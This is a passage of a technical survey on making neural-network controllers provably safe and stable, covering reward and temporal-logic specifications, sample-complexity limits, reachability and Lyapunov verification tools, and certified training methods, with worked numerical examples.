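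The two kinds of constraint coincide when the limit is zero. The cost is never negative, so an expected total of zero means failures have probability zero. Massiani and colleagues show that, for a deterministic plant, the problem then becomes an ordinary one restricted to the viability kernel, which is why penalties can solve it. With random disturbances, there may be no set that a controller can be certain of staying in. If the running example has Gaussian noise, a large enough gust will eventually come, so the designer has to choose an acceptable risk.

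### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, replaces the sum with a minimum. Let h be positive inside the allowed set and negative outside it, such as h(x) = 1 − |x| in the running example. The value of a state is the best worst moment that a controller can achieve from it:

V(x) = max over controllers of [min over t of h(x(t))].

A single violation makes the score negative, and no later action can raise it. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are exactly the viability kernel. The controller can hold the state at 0.5, so V is 0.5 there, but from 0.51 the state must eventually leave the set, so V is negative.

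In discrete time, V satisfies a counterpart of the Bellman equation:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

Learning V from this equation is awkward because the equation has false solutions, like the undiscounted Bellman equation for cost. If h never falls below −1, for example, then V = −1 everywhere also satisfies it. A discounted version removes this problem:

V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

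For bounded h, each update with this equation reduces the distance between any two candidate functions to at most γ times what it was, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Reinforcement learning can then estimate V from samples much as it estimates a return.

Discounting makes V too optimistic, because h(x) is at least as large as the minimum it partly replaces. In the running example, the discounted V is non-negative up to |x| = 0.9 at γ = 0.5 and up to 0.6 at γ = 0.8, although the controller can keep the state within the constraint only if it starts at |x| ≤ 0.5. A learner can reduce the error by raising γ towards 1 during training, but the states it labels safe may still include some from which the controller cannot avoid violating the constraint.

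The worst-moment objective also doesn't specify a task. Starting from x = 0.3, every controller that keeps |x| at or below 0.3 gets the same score, however much effort it uses. Engineers therefore often use V to decide when a backup controller should override one trained for the task, as in a safety filter.

### What rewards and logic can express

A penalty alone can sometimes express the specification exactly. If the plant is deterministic and the reward is −1 for leaving the set and zero otherwise, every controller that stays inside scores 0 and any that leaves scores less. The difficulties above came from adding other rewards. Randomness causes another difficulty that no penalty, however large, can fix.

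Suppose that one action carries a 10% risk of leaving the set at the first step and no risk afterwards. Another carries a 1% risk at every step, so it eventually leaves the set with probability 1. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted penalty is 0.1p for the first action and 0.092p for the second, so the learner prefers the second action whatever the value of p. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the preference, but the learner would again prefer the second action if its risk were 0.1% per step.

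Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove in general that no discounted reward a designer fixes before knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that the optimal policy maximizes the probability of staying in a set, or of reaching one. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history. The result is consistent with the theorem about penalties, because in that theorem the plant is deterministic and the designer may choose the penalty to suit it.

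Limit-average reward, the average reward per step over an infinite run, handles this case. The reward is 1 for every step until the state first leaves the set, and 0 from then on. The action with the single 10% risk averages 0.9 and the action with the recurring risk averages 0, which are their probabilities of staying in the set. If the plant can return to the set after leaving it, the reward has to depend on whether the state has ever left. A reward machine, a reward function with finite memory, can record this.

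Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the requirement directly. Its formulas combine facts about the current state with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Forward invariance is written as "always inside", and convergence to a region as "eventually always near the target". The learner maximizes the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

No single one of these languages can express everything the others can. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce, for finite MDPs and policies without memory. In the table below, a Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

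| Objective | Score of a policy | A ranking it can express | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | Three deterministic policies as good, better and best | "Never leaves" above every policy that leaves eventually, with all of the latter tied |
| Limit-average Markov reward | Long-run average per step | Three deterministic policies as good, better and best | Any preference between policies that differ only early in a run |
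| Temporal logic | Probability that the formula holds | "Never leaves" above every policy that leaves eventually, with all of the latter tied | Three deterministic policies as good, better and best, if the plant is deterministic |

The first row fails because discounted return changes smoothly with the policy, while the chance of staying in the set forever can jump. If a policy leaves the set with probability ε at each step, that chance is 0 for every positive ε and 1 at ε = 0. The last row fails because a formula is either true or false of a run, so it gives only two grades when nothing is random.

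Some requirements cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, even when the plant is fully known. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. In a smaller example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which choose the same action in both states, are optimal as well. For a known finite plant, a linear program can determine whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does. The paper also proves that two plants may each have a suitable reward while no single reward suits both, which is a problem for anyone who designs the reward before identifying the plant.

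Limit-average rewards can express more objectives when the reward function has memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) uses the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit adds nothing to an infinite average, so with a Markov reward, a car that never visits scores as well as one that visits once. A reward machine that counts visits can give 1 per step after the first visit and 0 after a second. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, settling a question Alur and colleagues had left open. The machine depends on the plant's states and actions, but the designer does not need to know the transition probabilities.

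### Why trials alone cannot establish "never"

Even when a language can state the requirement, a learner may not be able to meet it. Learning theorists usually ask for a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the learner must return a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward.

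Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL objective has such an algorithm if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run satisfies it. This condition holds for "stay inside for 100 steps" but not for "always inside" or "eventually reach the goal".

The proof uses two plants that look alike. In each, the starting state has two actions, both of which usually leave the state unchanged. In the first plant, action 1 leads to a permanently safe state with probability p, and action 2 leads to a forbidden state with probability p. The second plant swaps the two actions. The specification is never to enter the forbidden state. Always taking the right action satisfies it with certainty, while always taking the wrong one eventually violates it with probability 1.

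Until the learner sees one of the rare transitions, it has no evidence about which plant it faces. With N samples, the chance of seeing none is at least (1 − p)^N, and the policy it then returns has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on one of the two plants. To keep the probability of error at or below δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every plant. Yang and colleagues extended the argument to all the other infinite-horizon formulas by constructing a similar pair of plants for each one. They also tested existing algorithms for LTL objectives, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

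Discounted reward avoids this problem and remains learnable because it gives little weight to rare events, but for the same reason it cannot express "never". If p is tiny, the forbidden state will probably appear only after discounting has made it negligible, so either action is nearly optimal and the learner need not tell them apart.

Alur and colleagues independently reached the impossibility result for safety. They also showed that the best policy for a nearly correct model can be certain to violate the specification on the real plant, even when the error in the transition probabilities is arbitrarily small. For discounted return, by contrast, the simulation lemma bounds the loss that a small model error can cause.

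Both results assume that the learner must succeed on every finite MDP, and extra knowledge about the plant can overcome them:

- **The smallest transition probability.** If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then 459 samples of an action reveal any particular outcome with 99% confidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses this kind of bound to decide when an unseen transition can be ruled out.
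- **The time the plant takes to settle.** A known limit on this time restricts the set of possible plants and, as Yang and colleagues report, also restores a guarantee. It is not always enough by itself. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) studies tasks in which the state must keep returning to certain places. Up to logarithmic factors, its method needs 1/p + B/ε² samples per state and action, where B limits the settling time and p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities. The paper proves that no method can do substantially better, so the learner needs a value for p as well as B.

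A designer can also require the system to stay in the allowed set only over a finite horizon. This makes the objective learnable, but a run may meet it and still be certain to leave the set later. In the running example, a run that starts at 0.5001 can stay inside the set for 40 steps but must leave it by step 47. Alternatively, the designer can require convergence to the best policy only in the limit. The 2024 translation to limit-average rewards yields an algorithm that achieves this by solving a sequence of discounted problems, but the user cannot tell from the algorithm when its current policy is good enough to deploy.

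Engineers usually know more about a plant than the theorem assumes. If they know that the running example has the form x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) with no noise, two suitably different measurements determine a, b and therefore the whole viability kernel. A few trials are then enough to establish "never", because the equation is assumed to hold for untested states and times too.

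## Can a network that is already trained be proved stable or safe?

A trained network is a fixed formula with known weights. If the plant's equations are also known, whether the closed loop meets a specification is a mathematical question that needs no trials, though it can be very hard to answer. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a network is NP-complete even without a plant, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

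Most methods try to prove stability or safety for a simpler approximation that includes everything the network can do. Any such proof also holds for the network, but a failed proof may only mean that the approximation was too crude.

### Enclosing each neuron in a sector

One such method comes from a 2021 paper by Yin, Seiler and Arcak, which Li and colleagues list among the approaches based on convex optimisation. To see how it works, let a network with a single neuron control the running example:

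u = −0.6 tanh(x).

The function tanh(x) is close to x near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the controller is relatively weak far from the target. For |x| up to 2.46, w = tanh(x) lies between 0.4x and x. Control engineers call this region between two lines a sector, and it can be written as a quadratic inequality:

(w − 0.4x)(x − w) ≥ 0.

The proof uses only this inequality and ignores everything else about tanh. Take V(x) = x² as the Lyapunov function. V falls at every step if there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that

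(1.2x − 0.6w)² − x² + λ(w − 0.4x)(x − w) < 0 whenever x and w are not both zero,

because the last term is never negative inside the sector. With λ = 2 the left side is −0.36x² + 1.36xw − 1.64w², which is always negative because 1.36² is less than 4 × 0.36 × 1.64. Every run that starts within 2.46 of the target therefore converges. The true region of attraction ends at about 2.98, where the controller's push only just cancels the drift.

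A larger network has one such inequality for each neuron, each with its own λ. The Lyapunov function becomes V(x) = xᵀPx, with an unknown matrix P. The decrease condition then requires a certain matrix, which depends linearly on P and the λs, to be negative definite. Finding a suitable P and λs is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

The result depends on the sector. The only sector that holds for every x is the one between 0 and x. It includes w = 0, which amounts to switching the controller off. The plant is unstable without control, so no P and λ can satisfy the condition for this sector, although the real loop is stable near the target. Detailleur and colleagues use polynomial inequalities, which can describe a neuron more closely than a sector. Li and colleagues object that such methods need plants and networks with a particular structure and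 scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs).

### Following all the states at once

Reachability analysis starts with a set of states and computes a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating the calculation gives a series of sets, called a tube, that contains every run from the starting set. If the tube contains no forbidden states, none of those runs can reach one.

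The simplest version uses intervals. Take a network with two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), u = −0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂.

This equals −0.6x, the rule of the learner with gain 0.6, so the true state shrinks by 40% a step. Now let x lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

- h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
- u therefore lies between −0.6 and 0.6.
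- 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2.
- The next state, 1.2x + u, lies between −1.8 and 1.8.

The bounds are correct but wider than necessary, since the true range is −0.6 to 0.6. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, although u always has the opposite sign to x. The interval grows by 80% at each step and reaches ±357 after ten steps, while the true states lie within 0.006 of zero.

The shape of the computed set can also make it grow. Suppose a loop with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. A square of states stays the same size, but the upright square needed to enclose it is 1.41 times as wide. Repeating this enclosure at each step makes the computed square 32 times too wide after ten steps.

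Tighter methods keep track of how each quantity depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at least x and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. The next state is therefore at most

1.2x − 0.6x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3x + 0.3,

which is no more than 0.6. The same argument from below gives −0.6, so these linear bounds recover the exact range. In larger networks they leave some slack, which can still build up from step to step.

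Sasaki and colleagues report on a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify complete control loops. The 2026 competition had 12 benchmark plants and four tools. One of the tools, CORA, represents sets of states with polynomials. It proved the specification in 14 of its 23 test cases, disproved it in 7 and left 2 undecided. Some of its results are below.

| Plant | State variables | Time covered by the specification | CORA's verdict | Computing time |
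|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | proved for a smaller start set | 227 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted | 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | 95 s |

In the docking case, the computed set "explodes over time", as in the interval example, even though the simulated runs looked stable. The specification limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the other craft, and the fastest and closest starting states are already near that limit, with a speed of 0.396 against 0.403. For the cart-pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the start set to 40% of its width in each dimension. The two navigation controllers do the same task,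 so the difference in computing time comes from how they were trained.

None of these specifications covers more than 40 seconds of motion, but reachability analysis can sometimes bound the motion for all time. If the set computed after some number of steps fits inside the start set, the sets computed up to that step also contain all later motion.

### Checking a certificate box by box

A certificate covers all time through a condition on a single step, so errors do not build up along a run. Suppose that someone has supplied a candidate Lyapunov function V. Li and colleagues' tutorial, from May 2026, explains how their verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks it. The verifier accepts only box-shaped regions, whereas the condition has to hold on a level set of V. The tutorial therefore rewrites it so that every x in a box B must satisfy

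(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

States outside the level set satisfy the last part automatically.

The verifier bounds these expressions over the whole box. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the box and tries again, which is called branch and bound. Splitting helps even with plain intervals, as the two-neuron network shows. With V(x) = |x|, the question is whether the state moves closer to zero from every x between 0.5 and 0.9.

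| Box for x | Interval bounds on the next state | Every next state closer to zero than every x in the box? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.06 to 0.78 | undecided, since 0.78 is above 0.5 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.30 to 0.66 | yes |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.18 to 0.54 | undecided, since 0.54 is above 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.24 to 0.42 | yes |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.30 to 0.48 | yes |

The three boxes marked "yes" cover the whole range, so the claim is proved. α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds, which need fewer splits. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU and split along the dimension that contributes most to the bound. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving each side of a box four times gives 16 boxes for one variable and about 17 million for six.

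Splitting the states into smaller boxes cannot verify those next to the target. In the example, a box from a to b passes only if b is less than 4a/3, so no finite number of boxes reaches zero. Verifiers therefore either tolerate a tiny violation or leave out a small region around the target. Li and colleagues' theorem for continuous time leaves out such a region and proves that runs enter it and stay there. Proving that they converge to the target requires a separate argument, such as a check of the eigenvalues of the loop linearised there. The earlier controller that outputs zero within 0.001 of the target would pass a check that left out the states within 0.0012, although its target is unstable.

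An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas over real numbers, checks the same condition by searching the level set for a state that violates it. The solver dReal either proves that no such state exists or reports that one exists if the inequalities are relaxed by a small tolerance. In the second case, the user still has to check the state against the original inequalities. Li and colleagues consider these solvers much less scalable than their own, which can run existing dReal scripts after a one-line change.

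### Proved, refuted or undecided

α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole box, and then starts splitting. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

An unknown verdict means that the bounds were too loose to settle the question in the time allowed. It is not evidence of instability, and a longer run or a better method might still prove the property.

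What a counterexample refutes depends on what the verifier was checking. If it is a run that enters a forbidden state, the loop fails its safety specification. CORA looks for such runs by simulation and then recomputes them with reachable sets, because rounding errors could make a simulated violation spurious. A counterexample to a Lyapunov condition shows only that this V does not work. Take the loop

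x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂.

A stable loop can fail a stability test if the test uses the wrong function V. For example, one discrete-time linear loop is stable because both its eigenvalues are 0.5, but V = x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 4.25 in the first step from the state (0, 1). This V can't prove stability because the proof requires V to fall at every step. A different quadratic V would prove the loop stable.

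### How far the tools have come

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools run on equal-cost hardware. In the table below, two of the benchmarks concern certificates for control, and the third is an image classifier included for comparison.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network parameters | Cases | Average time limit | Best result |
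|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a planar quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 | 27 s | 68 proved, 12 refuted |
| Safety certificates for several plants | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | about 90 s | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 18 proved |

Only α,β-CROWN and a new tool, Vibecheck, solved the whole Lyapunov benchmark. NNV found 9 of the counterexamples and PyRAT found 8, but neither proved anything. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had described an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of boxes already settled. Its developers reported that it could cut running time on Lyapunov checks by more than half.

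A small network can be hard to verify. The image classifier has half a million times as many parameters as the network in the quadrotor benchmark, but its specifications cover only small changes to particular images. A stability or safety certificate has to hold over a whole region of states, where the network's behaviour varies much more.

The 68 proofs also don't establish that a drone flies stably. Each proof covers a randomly chosen ring of states between two levels of V. A full proof would need rings that cover the region and an argument for the states near the target. The plant in the benchmark is a small network trained to approximate a quadrotor, and the proofs hold only for that model.

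The verifiers can contain errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN, which came first. The α,β-CROWN error occurred in a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Rounding can also produce conflicting verdicts. On a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control cases, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and PyRAT reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one case received both verdicts. The organisers penalised neither tool. Their rules accept a counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, but do not count it as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

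### What sampling can establish

When no proof can be found, an engineer can still test the finished controller from random starting states. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N independent runs all meet the specification is (1 − p)^N. For that chance to be at least 5%, p can be at most about 3/N. In this way, 500,000 runs without a failure gave Yu and colleagues a limit of about six in a million.

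Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for a measured quantity. Each of 999 runs gets a score based on its worst moment, such as its smallest distance from an obstacle. If another run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest of the original scores is at most 1%. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV uses a method of this kind for networks too large for its exact analysis.

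Neither calculation depends on the number of state variables or the size of the network, and both require only a simulator or the plant itself, not the plant's equations. For the docking spacecraft, for which CORA gave no answer, 3,000 simulated runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that at most about one random start in 1,000 breaks the speed limit within 40 seconds.

Like Hertneck and colleagues' check on the reactor, these calculations apply only to runs of the same length as the test runs, with starts drawn in the same way. A proof covers every start in its region, however it arises. If a controller fails from one start in two million, a million random runs would miss the fault with a probability of 61%, but a sound verifier could not return "proved" for any region that contains the failing start. The difference matters most when an opponent chooses the starting state,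 or when normal operation keeps bringing the plant back to states that were rare in the test.

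## Can the property itself be used as the training objective?

A verifier may disprove a property of a trained network's closed loop, or fail to decide it, because training did not favour controllers for which the property can be proved. The network can instead be trained on the property itself, by penalising states that violate a certificate's inequality.

### A loss made from the conditions

Let a network π be the controller and a second network V the candidate Lyapunov function. For sampled states x₁ to x_N, a suitable loss is

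(1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(x_i)) + max(0, V(g(x_i)) − V(x_i)) ] + V(0)².

The first term penalizes states where V is negative, the second penalizes states where V increases over a step, and the last pushes V towards zero at the target. The closed loop g includes the controller π, so gradient descent can adjust π and V together.

Training a barrier function h requires three penalties: max(0, h(x_i)) at forbidden states, max(0, −h(x_i)) at states from which the closed loop must be able to start, and max(0, (1 − α)h(x_i) − h(g(x_i))) at states where h is positive or zero.

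In the running example with V(x) = |x|, the learner with gain 0.15 has a loss of 0.05|x| at every state, because the state grows by 5% a step. The learner with gain 0.6 has no loss, even though its mean-squared error is higher.

### Between the samples

*Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021) points out that a true Lyapunov function makes this kind of loss zero for any set of samples. However, zero loss on the samples does not guarantee a true Lyapunov function. Suppose the samples are 0.1 apart and a controller copies the expert, u = −0.3x, at each of them, but outputs −0.11 between samples, at x = 0.55. The loss is zero, but the next state is 1.2 × 0.55 − 0.11 = 0.55, so a state that reaches 0.55 stays there.

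A limit on slopes rules out such surprises. Let V(x) = |x|, let d(x) = V(g(x)) − V(x) be the change in V over a step, and suppose that the controller's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.3. Then d changes by at most 1.2 + 0.3 + 1 = 2.5 per unit of x. If d is at most −0.02 at a sample, it is negative at every state less than 0.02/2.5 = 0.008 away. The expert achieves that margin wherever |x| is at least 0.2, so about 100 samples, spaced 0.016 apart, are enough to prove that V falls wherever |x| is between 0.2 and 1. The argument fails closer to the target because the margin shrinks to zero.

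The samples therefore prove nothing without a slope bound, a margin and a gap-free grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does when a network copies an expert.

### Training against counterexamples

Most later work builds on Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a method they first presented in 2019. It alternates between a learner and a falsifier:

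1. Set the controller to the LQR solution for the plant linearised at the target, give V random weights, and draw a few hundred random states.
2. Train both on the loss, which in continuous time charges a positive rate of change of V instead of a rise over a step.
3. Ask the SMT solver dReal for a state where V is not positive or not falling.
4. Add any such states to the data and return to step 2. Stop when the solver proves that none exist.

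On an inverted pendulum, the method found a V that satisfies the conditions everywhere within a radius of 6. An older method based on polynomials gave an ellipse at most 1.75 across. Chang and colleagues also applied their method to path following, a hovering ducted fan and a two-link balancing robot. For the fan and the two-link robot, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble in the solver. Searching for counterexamples took less than a tenth as long as learning.

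A smaller example, from *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), shows what the falsifier contributes. The learner's first candidate met the conditions at all the random samples, but the procedure needed three rounds of learning and checking to produce a provably correct V.

The solver leaves out a small ball around the target, and meeting the two conditions only outside that ball does not guarantee stability. For example, with the unstable learner at gain 0.15, V(x) could be |x| up to 0.01 and 0.0001/|x| beyond. This V is positive, and it falls by about 5% a step from every state beyond 0.01 because the state is moving away from the target. But it has no level set that reaches beyond the ball without touching the edge of the region. Chang and colleagues define the region of attraction by such a level set, and the proof depends on it.

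Excluding a ball around the target can also hide a mistake. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the published code for the path-following example forces the steering to zero at the target. Following a circle requires constant, nonzero steering, so the closed loop does not stay at the target and the convergence guarantee fails.

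### When the loop does not end

The algorithm is not guaranteed to stop. If it keeps running, the engineer cannot tell whether the plant is impossible to stabilise over the chosen region, V is too simple a network, or gradient descent is stuck.

The solver's tolerance can also keep the loop going, because dReal may return a state that violates only a relaxed version of the conditions. Chang and colleagues note that such a state doesn't compromise correctness, since it is just one more sample. But the loss there is already zero, so training on it changes nothing, and the solver may return it again. Training with a margin helps prevent this.

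In practice, counterexample training depends heavily on the initial controller. Li and colleagues tried it on a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor without first training a working controller, and it failed in every run. New counterexamples accumulated faster than training removed them. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found that the 2019 method did not converge in reasonable time on plants with four or more state variables.

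### Training on proven bounds

Removing individual counterexamples does not make a network easy to verify. A 2024 method that searched for counterexamples by gradient ascent needed 8.9 hours to verify one quadrotor controller. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, instead train on the bounds that the verifier will later compute. They cover the region with boxes and minimise

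average over boxes of [ max(0, G + ε) + λ max(0, g* + ε) ] + a term for the size of the region.

G is a proven upper bound on the violation anywhere in the box, g* is the worst violation that a gradient search finds there, ε is a small margin, and λ is a weight. Without the last term, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V so large almost everywhere that hardly any state lies in the level set.

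The running example shows how training on interval bounds changes the controller. With gain 0.6, the bounds could not verify the box from 0.5 to 0.9, because they allow a next state of 0.78, which exceeds 0.5. The loss penalises the difference, 0.28, although every state in the box moves closer to the target. With gain 1.2, the bounds are −0.48 and 0.48, so the whole box passes in a single check. Training on bounds thus favours controllers that are easy to verify, even where an engineer might prefer another for other reasons, such as gain 0.6, which uses half the effort of gain 1.2.

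Splitting a box also lowers the loss. After each pass through the data, the algorithm halves every box on which it has not yet proved the property, along the dimension that reduces the loss most. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million in 1.5 hours of training, and 95.6% of them passed at the end. α,β-CROWN then loaded these boxes and settled the rest in 49 seconds by splitting them further. On the largest plant, a quadrotor that estimates its state from partial measurements, the check took 0.8 hours with the training boxes and more than 12 hours without them.

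Shi and colleagues certified much larger regions than earlier work did, but the regions fill a smaller share of the box as the number of state variables grows. They fill 88% of it for a pendulum with two state variables, 8% for a cart-pole with four, 1% for a quadrotor with six and 0.1% for a quadrotor with eight. Geometry explains part of the decline, since even a ball that touches every side of a six-dimensional box fills only 8% of it.

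### A loss that maps the region of attraction

A fixed box limits what training can certify. Li and colleagues avoid choosing one by using a theorem of Vladimir Zubov, which describes the exact region of attraction through a function W. W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and rises to 1 at its boundary. One choice is

W(x) = tanh(a × the integral over all time of |state|^p along the run from x).

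W is below 1 if the run converges fast enough for the integral to be finite, and W is 1 if the run never converges, because the integral is then infinite.

For the running example with k = 0.3 and a motor limited to 1, we replace the integral with a sum over steps and set p = 1 and a = 0.02. When the system starts at x = 1, the distances sum to 10, so W is 0.20. W is 0.54 at x = 3 and 0.97 at x = 4.9, and reaches 1 at x = 5, where the region of attraction ends.

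Simulating every run to convergence would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate only a short stretch and use the network's value at the end of it to estimate the rest, much as reinforcement learning does with the Bellman equation. Other terms of the loss enforce Zubov's differential equation for W, hold W near zero at the target and near 1 well outside the region, and train the controller to make W fall.

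Half the samples come from inside the current estimate of the region and half from where W is close to 1. Random sampling would almost always miss the inside, which for the cart-pole is less than 1% of the final training box. The box grows to include the farthest states that converging runs pass through. A second stage then removes counterexamples.

On the cart-pole, the region Li and colleagues certified had 330 times the volume that the method of Shi and colleagues achieved in the same tests. For the planar quadrotor the ratio was about 150,000, but the larger region passed only a gradient search for violations. The verifier proved only that a smaller set is forward invariant, which took 58 hours. The box that Shi and colleagues searched also has a volume of only about 5,400, so their method could not have certified the 6.6 million that Li and colleagues report.

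For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a longer search still often found violations after training. More than a million simulated runs all converged, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about three in a million for starting states drawn the same way.

### Certificates with built-in structure

Some conditions need no loss term if the form of V guarantees them. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use

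V(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|²,

where the network G stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V then lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|², so it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and only the decrease condition remains for training. *PolarNet* (2026) builds in a different property, a single critical point. In continuous time this matters because V cannot fall at a state where its slope is zero.

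On a pendulum, the structured V certified an average area of 132, compared with 40 for an ordinary network. It passed the verifier in the first round every time, while the ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average. But a quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx, also passed in one round, certified an area of 60 and took less time overall. On path tracking, when Ledesma Martin and Pauli extended the certified regions beyond the training box without retraining, the quadratic certified the larger area, 56 compared with 24. The evidence for using a neural certificate on plants with two state variables is therefore mixed.

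Wei and colleagues apply the argument about slopes and margins directly. They fix the Lipschitz constant of their networks in advance and use a loss that penalizes samples without the required margin. They also derive limits on curvature, which allow much larger boxes. In the running example, d is a straight line from 0.2 to 1, so its value and slope at 0.6 are enough to check the whole range, whereas the slope limit alone required 50 samples. In general, a curvature limit halves the exponent in the worst-case number of boxes, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

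Their certificates cover disturbances such as wind, so they prove that the state reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays near it. Checking took about 8 minutes for a planar quadrotor and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables.

### Signs at a single point

Forward invariance is a weaker requirement than convergence, and *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) uses this to train controllers for far larger plants. The safe set is a polytope, a region with flat faces. By Nagumo's theorem, it is forward invariant if the motion never points outwards at any face.

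A box is often the wrong shape. Let x₁ be the position of a mass, x₂ its velocity and u the force. At the corner (1, 1) of a square the position is increasing, whatever the force, so the state leaves. Cutting off that corner and the opposite one gives the set

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1.

With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the upper faces behave as follows:

- Where x₁ = 1, the third limit keeps x₂ at or below 0, so x₁ does not increase.
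- Where x₂ = 1, x₁ is between −1 and 0, so x₂ changes at a rate of at most −1.
- Where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at a rate of −2.

The lower faces mirror these, so the set is forward invariant.

With a neural controller, software computes a guaranteed bound on the outward rate over each whole face. For the example above, the method gives bounds of 0, −1 and −4/3, which are slightly looser than the exact rates but have the right signs. Harapanahalli and Coogan treat all the upper and lower limits together as one point in a larger system, and the bounds as that system's rates of change at that point. If every rate has the right sign, the polytope is forward invariant. The training loss adds a penalty for each wrong sign to any ordinary objective, such as imitation error.

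They tested the method on platoons of up to 28 vehicles that share one neural controller. The largest platoon has 56 state variables, and its polytope has 168 faces, with one bound for each. A method that splits the state space into boxes would produce 2⁵⁶ boxes (about 7 × 10¹⁶) even if it cut each dimension only once. Training took 25 minutes, including setup. The polytope must be chosen in advance, and its shape does not adapt to the controller. On a segway, the certified set was about 100 times smaller than that of FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of the set.

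The volumes below use each plant's own units and limits, so they are comparable only within a row.

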